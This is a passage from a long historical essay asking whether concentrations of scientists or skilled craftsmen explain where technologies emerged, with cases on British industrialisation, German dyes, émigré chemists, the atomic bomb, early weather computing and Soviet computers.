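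A country's most knowledgeable people probably did affect which of its cities industrialised, but this doesn't explain why Britain led. French cities all had the same national government, laws and technological gap with Britain. Comparing them removes the influence of those conditions, which makes the result more credible but doesn't measure their effect. Cities also grew mainly through migration, so a city with many subscribers may have gained people at the expense of others without making France as a whole grow faster. Britain had its own scientific societies, which were also associated with local innovation. If such elites helped in both countries, the difference between the countries must come mostly from something else.

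### Skilled mechanics

Kelly and colleagues think Britain's lead came from its craftsmen. Around 1750 the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a slide rest, a vital machine tool, some forty years before Henry Maudslay did so in England, but nobody in France developed it further. James Watt had an experimental steam engine in Scotland in 1768, but a badly fitting cylinder held him up until 1774, when he moved to a large metalworks in Birmingham. When asked what most hindered the building of engines, he answered, "It is always smith-work." Early spinning machines needed precise gears and rollers, which Lancashire's watchmakers and toolmakers could supply.

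To test the idea, Kelly and colleagues compared the 41 counties of England. They measured industrialisation by the share of men working in textiles in 1831. They measured the earlier supply of skill by the share of men over 60 in the 1851 census who were mechanics or toolmakers, most of whom would have started apprenticeships in the late 1790s. This share, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70 percent of the variation in textile employment between counties. Counties with a 1 percent larger share of mechanics had about 2 percent more textile employment, and counties with 1 percent higher wages had about 6 percent less. Literacy, local banks and distance to coal explained little of the remaining variation.

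The first mills opened before the 1790s, so they may have produced the skilled mechanics, rather than the other way round. Kelly and colleagues addressed this by using the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-18th century, which they expected to be lower where skilled metalworkers were already common. When they kept only the differences in skill that this earlier price predicts, the results did not change. This answers the objection if the price had no other connection with the later textile industry, which is plausible but impossible to prove. *The Wheels of Change* (2022) avoids the problem more directly by counting apprentices to millwrights, the craftsmen who built waterwheels and gearing, between 1710 and 1750. In an earlier version of that study, van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid found that the availability of these craftsmen strongly influenced the location of English industry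 on the eve of the Industrial Revolution.

Like the French study, these comparisons are within one country and have the same weakness as an explanation of why Britain led. Skilled workers' wages are better evidence. Kelly and colleagues report that highly skilled workers earned considerably less in England than in France, which suggests that England had more of them relative to demand. Many crossed the Channel for the higher pay, and in the early 19th century more than 10,000 English artisans were working in France.

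If this explanation is right, Britain led because of talent that academies and prizes don't record. Top-quality craftsmen made up at most 5 percent of the British workforce, and they learned from a master rather than at a university. Mokyr argues in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, a 2019 lecture, that they were better than craftsmen anywhere else and that they put the inventors' designs into practice.

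### High wages and cheap coal

*The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (Allen, 2013) explains the same events by the demand for machines. A machine that saves labour and burns fuel is worth developing only where labour is expensive and fuel is cheap. Allen argues that Britain was the place where both were true. Between 1700 and 1760, a London labourer earned about three times what a family needed for bare subsistence, while an Italian labourer earned barely enough. In the 1780s, a woman spinning by hand in England earned about a third more than one in France, after adjusting for prices. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came*, a summary of Allen's earlier book, explains that fuel mattered because Thomas Newcomen's engine, the first widely used steam engine, was so inefficient that it made a profit only where coal was very cheap.

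Stephenson (2019), in *Mistaken wages*, argues that the London building rates Allen used as wages were payments to contractors, who kept part of the money, and that English pay was no higher than elsewhere in Europe. Allen (2019), in *Real wages once more*, replies that her proposed correction of 20 to 30 percent is unpersuasive, and that no adjustment her evidence requires would change how England compares with the rest of the world. This reply is convincing for Italy, where the gap was threefold, but less so for France, where it was much smaller.

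Spinners' wages are also disputed. In *Wages at the wheel*, Humphries and Schneider find that spinners earned little even by the standards of women's work, and that their pay did not change in a way that could explain the invention of the spinning jenny, an early hand-powered machine. Allen objects that their data include too many part-time and low-quality workers. Humphries and Schneider have since enlarged their dataset and found the same result.

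Even if Allen's figures are right, English labour may not have been expensive relative to its output. Kelly and colleagues argue that English workers were better fed and more productive, so French labour was no cheaper for the same amount of work. An employer who pays a third more and gets a third more output has no extra reason to buy a machine. The textile industry also mechanised in the low-wage north of England and declined in the high-wage south, which is hard to reconcile with Allen's theory. Pseudoerasmus (2016) points out in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution* that Scotland industrialised at almost the same time as England despite different wages. Allen can answer that northern labourers still earned 50% more than subsistence in the early 18th century, and that the relevant comparison is between countries rather than regions.

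In 1800 water supplied about 70 percent of Britain's industrial power and coal 20 percent, and steam drove at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton spinning. Kelly and colleagues think coal mattered more as a source of heat than of power. Cheap coal let Birmingham, Sheffield and the Liverpool area build up metal trades over centuries, and the mechanics trained in those trades. If they are right, coal did give Britain an advantage, as Allen argues, but much of that advantage came through the mechanics' skills.

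### Patents, markets and Parliament

Patent law is another possible explanation for Britain's lead. England granted patents without examination, whereas inventors in France before 1791 had to ask for a privilege that officials could refuse. France then adopted a law based on English practice, with fees about half as high. By 1844 it had issued about 12,600 patents under that law, compared with about 8,700 in England over the same years. Yet Britain kept its industrial lead. The earlier difference in patent law could still explain the lead if Britain had already established it by 1791. But more than 40 percent of a sample of 759 British mechanics and engineers never took out a patent, so many of them must have had other reasons to innovate.

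Rosenberger and colleagues used patents differently, as a record of what people invented. They built a model in which inventors must first acquire existing knowledge, and used British and French patents to estimate how hard this was in each country. In the model, better access to knowledge made Britain grow about half a percentage point a year faster than France for the first few decades. The actual gap in industrial growth in the early 19th century was between 0.6 and 1.2 points. Britain's easier access outweighed France's larger pool of potential inventors in the model, which is a counterexample to forecasting from population.

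Nobody can observe access to knowledge directly, so anything else that led British people to patent more, such as better customers or more capital, could appear in the model as better access. Rosenberger and colleagues checked their estimates against the number of books in each language. The technologies in which Britain had better estimated access also had more printed material in English relative to French. This makes it more likely that the estimates reflect access to knowledge, but publishers also print more about industries that are already thriving.

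Markets may have mattered because cheap transport let regions specialise. England had 1,400 miles of navigable river by 1760 and added 2,600 miles of canal by 1830. Kelly and colleagues argue that this pushed areas with poor soil into manufacturing. But such areas in southern Ireland and northern France also had large cottage industries and did not mechanise in the same way. They respond that a larger market helped only where there were mechanics to build the machines.

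The political explanation starts with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and gave Britain stable institutions. De Courson and colleagues found that countries whose parliaments met more often had more scientific output per head, though this is evidence about science rather than industry. The main objection is that one revolution in one country, most of a century before the cotton mills, cannot show what caused the mills. Squicciarini and Voigtländer also found that French cities with more subscribers grew faster both before and after 1800, under very different regimes. They add that national institutions may still have helped Britain, since a comparison within France cannot rule this out. France's later growth also benefited from its new patent system and legal code, which suggests that institutions matter.

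### The three questions

Before steam and cotton became industries, neither country had a clear advantage in top scientists. France was stronger in mathematics and the theory of machines, and Britain in experimental physics and scientific output per head. The available counts do not separate the scientists each country trained from those who worked there. Britain both trained and employed more skilled mechanics, even though some of those it trained went to work in France.

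Britain led in industry. It also had cheap coal, flexible apprenticeships, better access to technical knowledge and a more stable government than France. France lost trade and access to British know-how during the Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars, and by 1815 it was about a generation behind. Local banking explains little of the pattern within England, and the migration of skilled workers favoured France.

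France had the best scientists between 1815 and 1830 but did not take the lead in machinery, so the strong version of the talent claim fails if talent means scientists. This does not refute the weak version, because the two countries were nearly equal in science at the start and differed in much else by the end. A forecaster in 1770 would have done better to count toolmakers than members of academies, but would first have had to know that the next important technologies would depend on precise metalwork.

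## German scientists, their emigration and the atomic bomb

Mechanics mattered more than scientists in the first cotton mills, but by the late 19th century some new industries depended directly on university research. Synthetic dyes were one of the first, and are probably the strongest case for the claim that top scientists determine where a technology emerges. Six of the first ten Nobel prizes in chemistry, from 1901 to 1910, went to people working in Germany, including the Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff. By the First World War, German firms made most of the world's dyes.

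A generation later, the Nazi government drove out many of Germany's best scientists, and some of them helped the US build the atomic bomb. Counting scientists by where they trained rather than where they worked therefore makes a large difference for the bomb, though not for most technologies.

### Chemists and the dye industry

The synthetic dye industry began in London. In 1856 William Henry Perkin, a teenage student at the Royal College of Chemistry, accidentally made a purple dye while trying to synthesise quinine, a malaria drug. Murmann (2002), in *The Coevolution of Industries and National Institutions*, found that British and French firms introduced all the new dyes of the next five years, while German and Swiss firms copied them. Perkin's teacher, the German chemist August Wilhelm Hofmann, expected Britain to become the world's largest producer. Instead, Germany had about half of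 the world market by 1870 and about 85 percent by 1914, when Britain had 3 percent. Murmann notes in *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* that estimates of the German share vary between 75 and 90 percent.

Access to raw materials and customers doesn't explain Germany's lead in synthetic dyes. The main raw material was coal tar, and German firms imported much of theirs from Britain, which mined about six times as much coal as Germany in 1859. The obvious customer was the cotton industry, and Britain's had 23 times as many spindles as Germany's in 1852 and still five times as many in 1913. Switzerland, which had no coal, became the second-largest dye producer.

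Murmann compiled a database of every dye firm that existed between 1857 and 1914, including the failures:

| | Firms that entered | Firms that closed | Still operating in 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 116 | 91 (78%) | 25 |
| Britain | 47 | 36 (77%) | 11 |
| United States | 35 | 25 (71%) | 10 |

Germany had many more firms than Britain, although a German firm was no more likely to survive. Murmann thinks Germany had more firms mainly because it had more skilled chemists who could start or staff them. This can only be part of the explanation for Germany's lead. It had about twice as many surviving firms as Britain but nearly thirty times the market share, because three of its firms, Bayer, Hoechst and BASF, had grown very large.

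Germany's advantage was a large and reliable supply of well-trained chemists, a much broader group than the top one in 10,000. Most of the chemists behind this success were not geniuses. Britain had scientists as eminent as any in Germany, such as Michael Faraday and Humphry Davy, but they didn't train large numbers of students. In Germany, Justus von Liebig developed a course in which students did original research, and his pupils taught others the same way. Germany had about 30 university departments of organic chemistry when France had two main centres. After the leading French teacher of industrial chemistry died in 1867, France trained almost no new organic chemists of high quality for years.

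At first Germany trained more chemists than it could employ, and by the early 1860s some of them were working in Britain. One was Heinrich Caro, who later directed research at BASF. Hofmann returned to Germany in 1865 to head a new laboratory in Berlin. As jobs in Germany improved, British firms had to pay more than German firms did to attract good German chemists.

After 1877 all the larger German dye firms also put these chemists to work in new research laboratories, which were among the first in any industry. The firms worked closely with universities. Bayer, for example, first sent Carl Duisberg, a new chemist who later ran the company, to a laboratory at the University of Strasbourg for six months to study problems that interested Bayer.

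Patent law helped German firms in two ways. Before 1877 Germany had no effective patent protection, so its firms could copy foreign dyes freely. In France, by contrast, a court gave one company, La Fuchsine, such a broad patent that the police closed down many of its competitors, and at least seven firms moved production to Switzerland, which had no patent law. Germany adopted a patent law in 1877, when its firms had begun to invent dyes, and according to ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008), the dye industry obtained a special clause for chemicals. Companies could then profit from their laboratories' discoveries without immediately losing them to imitators.

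The supply of chemists was also partly a result of the industry's success. Dye companies lobbied for more chemistry professors, and a director of Bayer sat in the Prussian parliament. At the end of the nineteenth century, Prussia spent £476,000 a year on its universities, while the British government spent £26,000. British dye firms were too small to have much political influence, and many British chemical companies were reluctant to hire graduates. In a 1902 survey of 502 chemists in British industry, only 59 had a degree. A count of chemists in 1900 would therefore have measured the effects of Germany's lead as well as its cause. A count in the 1850s would have been a fairer test, and it would still have favoured Germany, but by much less than 85 to 3.

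### The dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that forced civil servants of Jewish descent out of their jobs. German professors were civil servants, and more than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. Scientists usually leave a department for reasons connected with its quality, which makes it hard to know whether their departure caused a later decline. Researchers treat the dismissals as a natural experiment because the government chose people by ancestry, and in a few cases by politics, which had nothing to do with the quality of their departments.

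Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings and equipment to Allied bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments later recovered. Losing the most eminent scientists was especially damaging to output.

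In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) summarise related work by Waldinger suggesting that output stayed low because the departments hired weaker people afterwards, not because the scientists who remained became less productive without their colleagues. Good scientists seem to have mattered partly because they attracted or selected other good scientists.

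*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) finds a similar pattern in Ukraine, where the loss of scientists explains more of the wartime fall in research output than damage to buildings does.

This is some of the best evidence that talented people are harder to replace than the places where they work. But it concerns scientific research, and a technology may need equipment that no university has. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) notes that laboratories and basic equipment are easy to replace because anyone can buy them. The factories that produced the material for the first atomic bombs were hard to replace and could not simply be bought.

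### Émigré chemists and American patents

Moser and colleagues looked at what the US gained. They started with all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 of whom the Nazis dismissed. Of the dismissed chemists, 26 later worked in the US and 26 in Britain.

They then divided American chemical patents into 166 fields, using the patent office's categories, and compared two groups of fields. In 60 fields, at least one émigré to the US held an American patent between 1920 and 1970. In the other 106, other German chemists held patents but no émigré to the US did. Restricting the comparison to fields where German chemists were active helps remove differences between chemistry and other technologies. The numbers below are patents by American inventors per field per year, excluding the émigrés' own.

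| | Before the dismissals | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Fields with patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The raw difference between the two changes is 108 patents a year. Moser and colleagues adjust for foreign patenting, the age of each field, and agreements between firms to share patents. This lowers the difference to 75 patents a year, or 31 percent of the average in the comparison fields.

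Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow, Moser and colleagues instead used the fields in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when they could not have been planning careers in America. American patenting in those fields rose by 58 patents a year more than elsewhere, or 24 percent. But those fields were only about 34 percentage points more likely than others to later have an émigré's patent. If the émigrés caused the whole increase, their effect in the fields they entered must have been about three times as large, an estimated 71 percent.

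The larger estimate is consistent with historical accounts in which the US did not get the best émigrés. Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent ones, and antisemitism kept others out of American jobs. The chemical company DuPont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

However, both estimates are based on few people. Only 13 of the émigrés had any American patents, and together they had 157. In the 24 fields with just one émigré patent, the increase was small and could have been due to chance. When Moser and colleagues allowed each field to follow its own earlier trend, the estimates became much less precise, and some became smaller. They acknowledge that their main figures may be too high. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for either percentage.

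The increase in patenting came from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. American chemists already working in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' collaborators, and the collaborators' own collaborators, also patented more. The gap between the two groups of fields took until the 1950s and early 1960s to reach its widest. Recruiting talent can therefore change a country's technology a great deal, but a forecaster looking at the patent record in 1940 would have seen very little of that change.

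### From fission in Berlin to a bomb in New Mexico

The study leaves out physicists, whose war work was often secret and rarely led to patents. The evidence on physicists comes from the history of the atomic bomb.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in Berlin in December 1938. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany that summer, worked out the physics with her nephew Otto Frisch. German officials convened a group of scientists to study the new energy source in April 1939, and the army took over the work that September. This "Uranium Club" included Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics. Yet the US tested the first bomb in July 1945, and Germany never built a working reactor.

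Two refugees in Britain, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, made the decisive calculation. In March 1940, then at Birmingham, they wrote a memorandum explaining how a bomb could work. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. They showed that a fairly small lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode, using fast neutrons, which do not have to be slowed down as in a reactor. They seriously underestimated the amount needed, but the essential physics was right, and governments could act on it. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that the lack of anything like this memorandum in Germany was the greatest obstacle to a German bomb.

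Refugees were also prominent in the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the weapon. Moser and colleagues name Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe as its core. Their list omits important people who were not refugees from Germany, including Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. But German universities had trained many of the Americans' leading physicists too. Of the five refugees, only Bethe was born in Germany, but Szilard, Wigner and Teller took doctorates there, as did Oppenheimer.

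The programmes differed far more in scale than in the quality of their best physicists:

| | Germany | United States, with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Leading scientists | Heisenberg, Hahn, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Paul Harteck | Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Bethe |
| Refugees from Nazi rule | Germany had driven them out | Frisch, Peierls, Bethe, Szilard, Teller and others |
| Budget | 8–10 million marks (about $3–4 million) | about $2 billion |
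| Workforce | fewer than 1,000 scientists | about 125,000 people at the peak |
| Industrial plant | experimental reactors and small enrichment tests | three uranium enrichment plants and three large reactors |
| Priority in 1942 | the army gave the project up | the government expanded it enormously |

DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* gives the lower German budget and the number of scientists. Most of the other figures come from Popp and colleagues. At the 1940 exchange rate, the Americans spent about 500 times as much as the Germans. Relative to the size of each economy, they still spent about 200 times as much.

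Very little of that money paid for physicists. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, cost $1.19 billion. The reactors and chemical works at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium, the other possible bomb material, cost $390 million. Los Alamos cost about $74 million, less than 4 percent of the total. The electricity for one of the Oak Ridge plants cost nearly $8 million, about twice the whole German nuclear budget. Even so, by mid-August 1945 Oak Ridge had produced only enough uranium for one bomb.

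### Whether Germany lacked people, resources or the decision to try

The German scientists gave their own explanations for not building a bomb in August 1945, when the British were holding ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* describes their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Weizsäcker said that they had failed because, on principle, the physicists had not wanted to succeed. Hahn did not believe him, and Erich Bagge, another of the ten, called the idea absurd. Weizsäcker's version became famous after the war, but it was convenient for people who had worked for Hitler's government, so it deserves little weight without other evidence.

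*Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) is more sympathetic to Heisenberg and emphasizes resources. By 1941 he had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years and was beyond Germany's wartime means. On this view, his judgement was reasonable and he was relieved by it.

Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, blames the country's leaders for its failure to build a bomb. In *Nazis and the Bomb*, an essay for American public television, he writes that they did not really try, although Germany did not lack "the scientists, resources, or will". He thinks the scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had.

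Popp and colleagues agree that the state never started a bomb programme, but they don't think the scientists tried either. Heisenberg discussed an explosive in half a page of a 42-page report on reactors, and he described something like a reactor blowing up. Weizsäcker realised in 1940 that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, now called plutonium, but the army's review of the project in February 1942 shows that nobody had followed this up. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, also rejects Walker's suggestion that nobody in Britain or the US understood bomb physics much better than the Germans did by the summer of 1942. Frisch and Peierls, and the British and American committees that followed them, had already considered how much material a bomb needed, how to set it off and how large the explosion would be. Reed's argument is stronger, because there are documents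 of this British and American work and no German equivalent.

German physicists had spare capacity during the war, which is hard to reconcile with a simple shortage of them. German journals published some 500 wartime papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by leading members of the field, and Heisenberg found time to edit a book on cosmic radiation. Popp and colleagues think that these physicists were more than capable of repeating the work of Frisch and Peierls, but that nobody asked them to and nobody volunteered.

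The emigration may still have mattered. Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum without official instructions, and they had learned physics from many of the same teachers as the Uranium Club. If such a calculation depends on someone happening to be curious, a country with more good physicists is more likely to get it, and emigration had moved some of them from Germany to Britain. No one can know whether Frisch or Peierls would have done the same work in Berlin, or would have wanted to.

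How much Germany spent on a bomb depended on its choices as well as its means. It spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, which Popp and colleagues consider as heavy a burden on its economy as the Manhattan Project was on the American one. They still think a uranium bomb was economically out of reach, and say that Oak Ridge cost three times as much as the V-2. But at their own exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, Oak Ridge cost only one and a half times as much, and relative to the size of the two economies it cost less than the V-2. Their technical objections are stronger. Germany would have had to develop enrichment on an enormous scale and protect the plants from Allied bombers. Plutonium would have been cheaper, and they think a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944 if a determined programme had begun by about mid-1940. But Germany had just defeated France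 that summer and saw no need for a new weapon, and by the time the war was going badly it was too late to start.

Germany probably failed mainly because nobody made the case for a bomb in time and the government did not commit to one. Even after a commitment, the project would have needed more resources and would still have been unlikely to succeed. American leaders overestimated what Germany's physicists were doing, partly because they knew how good those physicists were, and this helped persuade them to build the bomb first. Walker argues that the US would hardly have spent so much without credible reports of a German project.

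### Where the scientists trained and where they worked

Britain led at first in inventing dyes, but Germany took over industrial leadership. Germany had trained more organic chemists before the industry began, and by the 1870s it also employed most of the best ones. Britain had more coal, far more customers and a head start, so Germany's success is good evidence for the weak version of the claim. It is less clear how much credit the chemists themselves deserve, because Germany also had the universities that trained them, the companies that used them well and, for two decades, the freedom to copy.

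Whether the number of top scientists predicts where the atomic bomb was invented depends on which scientists one counts. By 1933 Germany had trained a large share of the world's leading theoretical physicists, including people who later worked on each side. A forecast based on where scientists had trained would therefore probably have favoured Germany, wrongly. By 1942 the US and Britain employed more of the relevant people, so a forecast based on where scientists worked would have been right. But the US also had the larger economy, abundant electricity, factories beyond the reach of enemy bombers and a government willing to use these resources. A forecast based on those advantages would also have favoured the US, so the bomb is weak evidence that talent decided the outcome, even though refugees made some of the most important discoveries behind it.

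## Early computers: weather forecasting and the Soviet Union

The electronic computer, like the atomic bomb, came out of the Second World War. For about twenty years afterwards, computers were so scarce that many scientists who could have used one had no access to one. Two cases from those years help separate the effect of scientists' talent from that of their equipment. One is numerical weather prediction, which calculates tomorrow's weather from today's by solving the equations of the atmosphere. The other is the Soviet Union, whose mathematicians and physicists were among the best in the world but whose computer industry fell far behind the American one.

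### A European theory and an American computer

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by using the laws of physics to calculate the atmosphere's future state from its present one. In Britain, Lewis Fry Richardson set out the steps for this calculation in 1922 and tried them by hand, but his forecast was badly wrong.

Many of the people who later made the idea work had learned from Bjerknes or his pupils. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swede, joined Bjerknes's institute in Bergen in 1919. He went to the US in 1926 on a one-year fellowship and stayed for more than twenty years. Sörlin (2015), in *A Tribute to the Memory of Carl-Gustaf Rossby*, credits him with founding the first American department of meteorology, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He later led another at the University of Chicago, and the two universities trained about 2,700 meteorologists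 during the Second World War. Rossby brought the young American mathematician Jule Charney to Chicago. From 1948 Charney worked on weather prediction at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where John von Neumann was building a computer.

Charney's main contribution was to find equations that a slow computer could solve. The full equations of the atmosphere describe fast waves as well as the weather. A computer solves them for a grid of points in small time steps, and faster waves require shorter steps. Including the fast waves would have required more arithmetic than any computer of the time could do. These waves have little effect on the weather, so Charney derived simpler equations that left them out.

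The simplest version treats the atmosphere as a single layer and tracks how the air rotates. It assumes that each parcel of air keeps the same total rotation, which is its spin relative to the ground, ζ, plus the spin it gets from the Earth's rotation, f, so d(ζ + f)/dt = 0. Since f increases towards the North Pole, air that moves north loses some of its spin relative to the ground, and this is enough to make large weather systems drift and change shape.

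Von Neumann's computer was late, so the US Weather Bureau arranged time on ENIAC, an army machine in Maryland. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch 2008) describes how five meteorologists worked there for 33 days and nights from March 1950, punching about 100,000 cards. They made four forecasts on a grid of 304 points. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute.

Lynch recalculated the forecasts with modern data and found that they were only modestly good. By the usual measure of average error, only one of the four was better than assuming the weather would not change. Three did substantially better on a measure of how well they predicted gradients, which matter more to forecasters. Two years later, Charney's group could make the same forecast on the Princeton computer in five minutes. Neither the people nor the equations had improved nearly that much, so daily forecasts became practical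 mainly because of the new machine.

### Routine forecasts in five countries

Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, compares when five countries obtained a computer for weather work and when they began using it for operational forecasts:

| | First computer for weather work | First operational forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 (BESK) | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 (IBM 701) | 1955 |
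| Japan | 1959 (IBM 704) | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 (Bendix G-20) | 1963 |
| Britain | 1959 (Ferranti Meteor) | 1965 |

The dates match in every country except Britain, and Yang takes this as evidence that computers were critical. Computers were necessary, but a weather service usually bought one because its leaders had already decided to use it, so the date of purchase partly reflects their commitment. In Canada, for example, the leaders of the weather service did not believe in the method, and they got a computer only because the research director, Michael Kwizak, persisted.

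Sweden came first, although it had failed to buy an American computer. In 1948 the US State Department signalled that it would tightly control exports of such machines, so a Swedish government board decided to build its own. Swedish engineers could still learn in America, and one of them, Erik Stemme, went to Princeton and returned in 1950 to develop BESK, which followed von Neumann's design closely. BESK began operating in December 1953 and was briefly the fastest computer in the world.

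Rossby had moved back to Stockholm in 1947. He asked von Neumann to help the visiting Swedes and brought over Norman Phillips, an American colleague who rewrote the ENIAC program for BESK. The national weather institute thought the work was too experimental to sponsor, so Rossby turned to the Swedish Air Force. The Air Force used the forecasts in a military exercise in 1954, in the spring according to Sörlin and in September according to Yang. History of Information's *The Royal Swedish Air Force Weather Service Computes the First Routine Real-Time* dates the first routine forecasts to December 1954, when the Air Force began making them three times a week for the North Atlantic.

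Sweden's lead lasted only a few months, and it owed a lot to the US. Rossby wrote in 1957 that two thirds of his funding still came from the US, and Sörlin describes the Stockholm and Princeton teams as close partners rather than rivals. Even so, Sweden probably would not have come first without Rossby. Von Neumann had wanted him to run the Princeton project, but it succeeded without him, perhaps because the US had several other people who could do the job. A single researcher's move probably matters much more to a small country than to a large one.

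Japan had the researchers but no suitable computer. Shigekata Syono, a professor at Tokyo University, set up a group in 1950, and one of his students, Kanzaburo Gambo, spent two years with Charney in Princeton. The group was the first to use Charney's kind of model to predict typhoon paths. Its largest sponsor was a newspaper, and it used a Fujitsu computer built from electromechanical relays, which was far slower than American machines. The weather agency got an IBM computer in 1959 and began operational forecasts within the year.

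By then many of Syono's students were leaving. Kimoto, in *The Pioneer in Climate Modeling, S. Manabe*, blames a shortage of jobs for young scientists in postwar Japan, and Yang counts almost a dozen of the group who moved to American universities in the 1950s and early 1960s. *二战后美国三个大气模式中心的美日组合* (2014), an article in a Chinese meteorological journal, notes that the three leading American atmospheric modelling centres each started with an American and a Japanese scientist in charge of the work. One of the Japanese scientists was Syukuro Manabe, who later won a Nobel Prize for modelling the climate. The Olympiad studies could not show how much of migrants' success came from moving, but Manabe clearly benefited in at least one way, because his models needed computers that Japan did not have in the 1950s.

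Britain had excellent meteorologists and had built some of the first computers. Its Met Office borrowed time on machines owned by a catering company and by Manchester University. But Reginald Sutcliffe, who ran the research, wanted a more realistic model than Charney's, and it needed more computing power than he could get. He also had mixed feelings about automating forecasts, writing in 1956 that if machines ever forecast the weather reliably, "one satisfying profession will be lost to man".

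The Met Office got its own computer in 1959 but did not issue operational computer forecasts until November 1965. John Mason had just become director and gave the staff a month to start, though they had asked for six to twelve. Yang gives Mason much of the credit. But the Met Office also upgraded to a far faster computer that year, so Mason may have arrived just as the job became feasible.

American officials were more patient with poor results. According to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, the civilian, air force and navy weather services set up a joint forecasting unit in July 1954. Its first forecasts were disappointing, but the unit kept producing them every day, which exposed practical problems such as entering data by hand. Computer forecasts started to beat human ones only around 1960, and a country with brilliant researchers and a fast machine could easily have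 given up before then.

### Soviet mathematicians and their computers

The Soviet Union had one of the largest scientific workforces in the world, but its total is hard to compare with the American one because the two countries' statistics used different definitions of scientists and engineers. Mathematicians are easier to compare because a single database covers both countries. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) counted 12,224 Soviet mathematicians and 29,392 American ones who had published between 1970 and 1989. The Soviet count may be too low, since mathematicians in secret institutes had more trouble publishing. Even so, the Soviet Union probably had fewer publishing mathematicians than the US, though many of them were outstanding.

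Soviet mathematicians also worked on different subjects from American ones. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 in statistics. They were weak in computer science too, which Borjas and Doran attribute to limited Soviet funding for fields that needed equipment. A count of Soviet computer scientists would therefore have predicted the country's weakness in computing, but the count was low partly because the shortage of computers had kept people out of the field.

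The first Soviet computers were not far behind Western ones. Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev had a small electronic computer working by 1951, one of the first in continental Europe. Lebedev later designed the BESM-6, which went into production in 1968 and could do about a million operations a second. The Soviet Union had much more trouble making computers in large numbers.

*The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) describes warnings about this found in declassified archives. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, reported that the Soviet Union lagged behind the US by a factor of 22 in the number of computers it produced and by a factor of 65 in their power. Production was also split between many designs, and programs written for one often could not run on another. One ministry was due to make 800 computers in 1970 across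 13 models, an average of about 60 of each.

### The decision to copy IBM

In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet planners wanted something similar and decided to copy the System/360. Their series was called Ryad, the Russian word for "row".

Accounts of when they decided differ by five years. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says that a senior Academy official leaked the decision around 1964. The official history dates it to December 1969, but that is when an agreement was made with Eastern European countries to develop the machines together, which is too late for the original decision. In *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, Levin, a computer scientist who took part, recalls that practical work on the first models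 started in the second half of 1967.

On 30 December 1967 the government also approved an expansion of the industry that called for 24,300 computers by 1975, 40 new factories and the reconstruction of 56 old ones. Memoirs and histories often blame this decree for ending independent Soviet design. Bodrova and colleagues, who read the original text after it became available in 2025, disagree because it ordered more Soviet computers as well as licences for foreign equipment. They blame the failure to carry it out. By June 1969 the government had cut the funding to little more than a third of the approved amount, and the new institute in charge of Ryad was short of equipment and specialists, especially mathematicians, even though the country had thousands of them.

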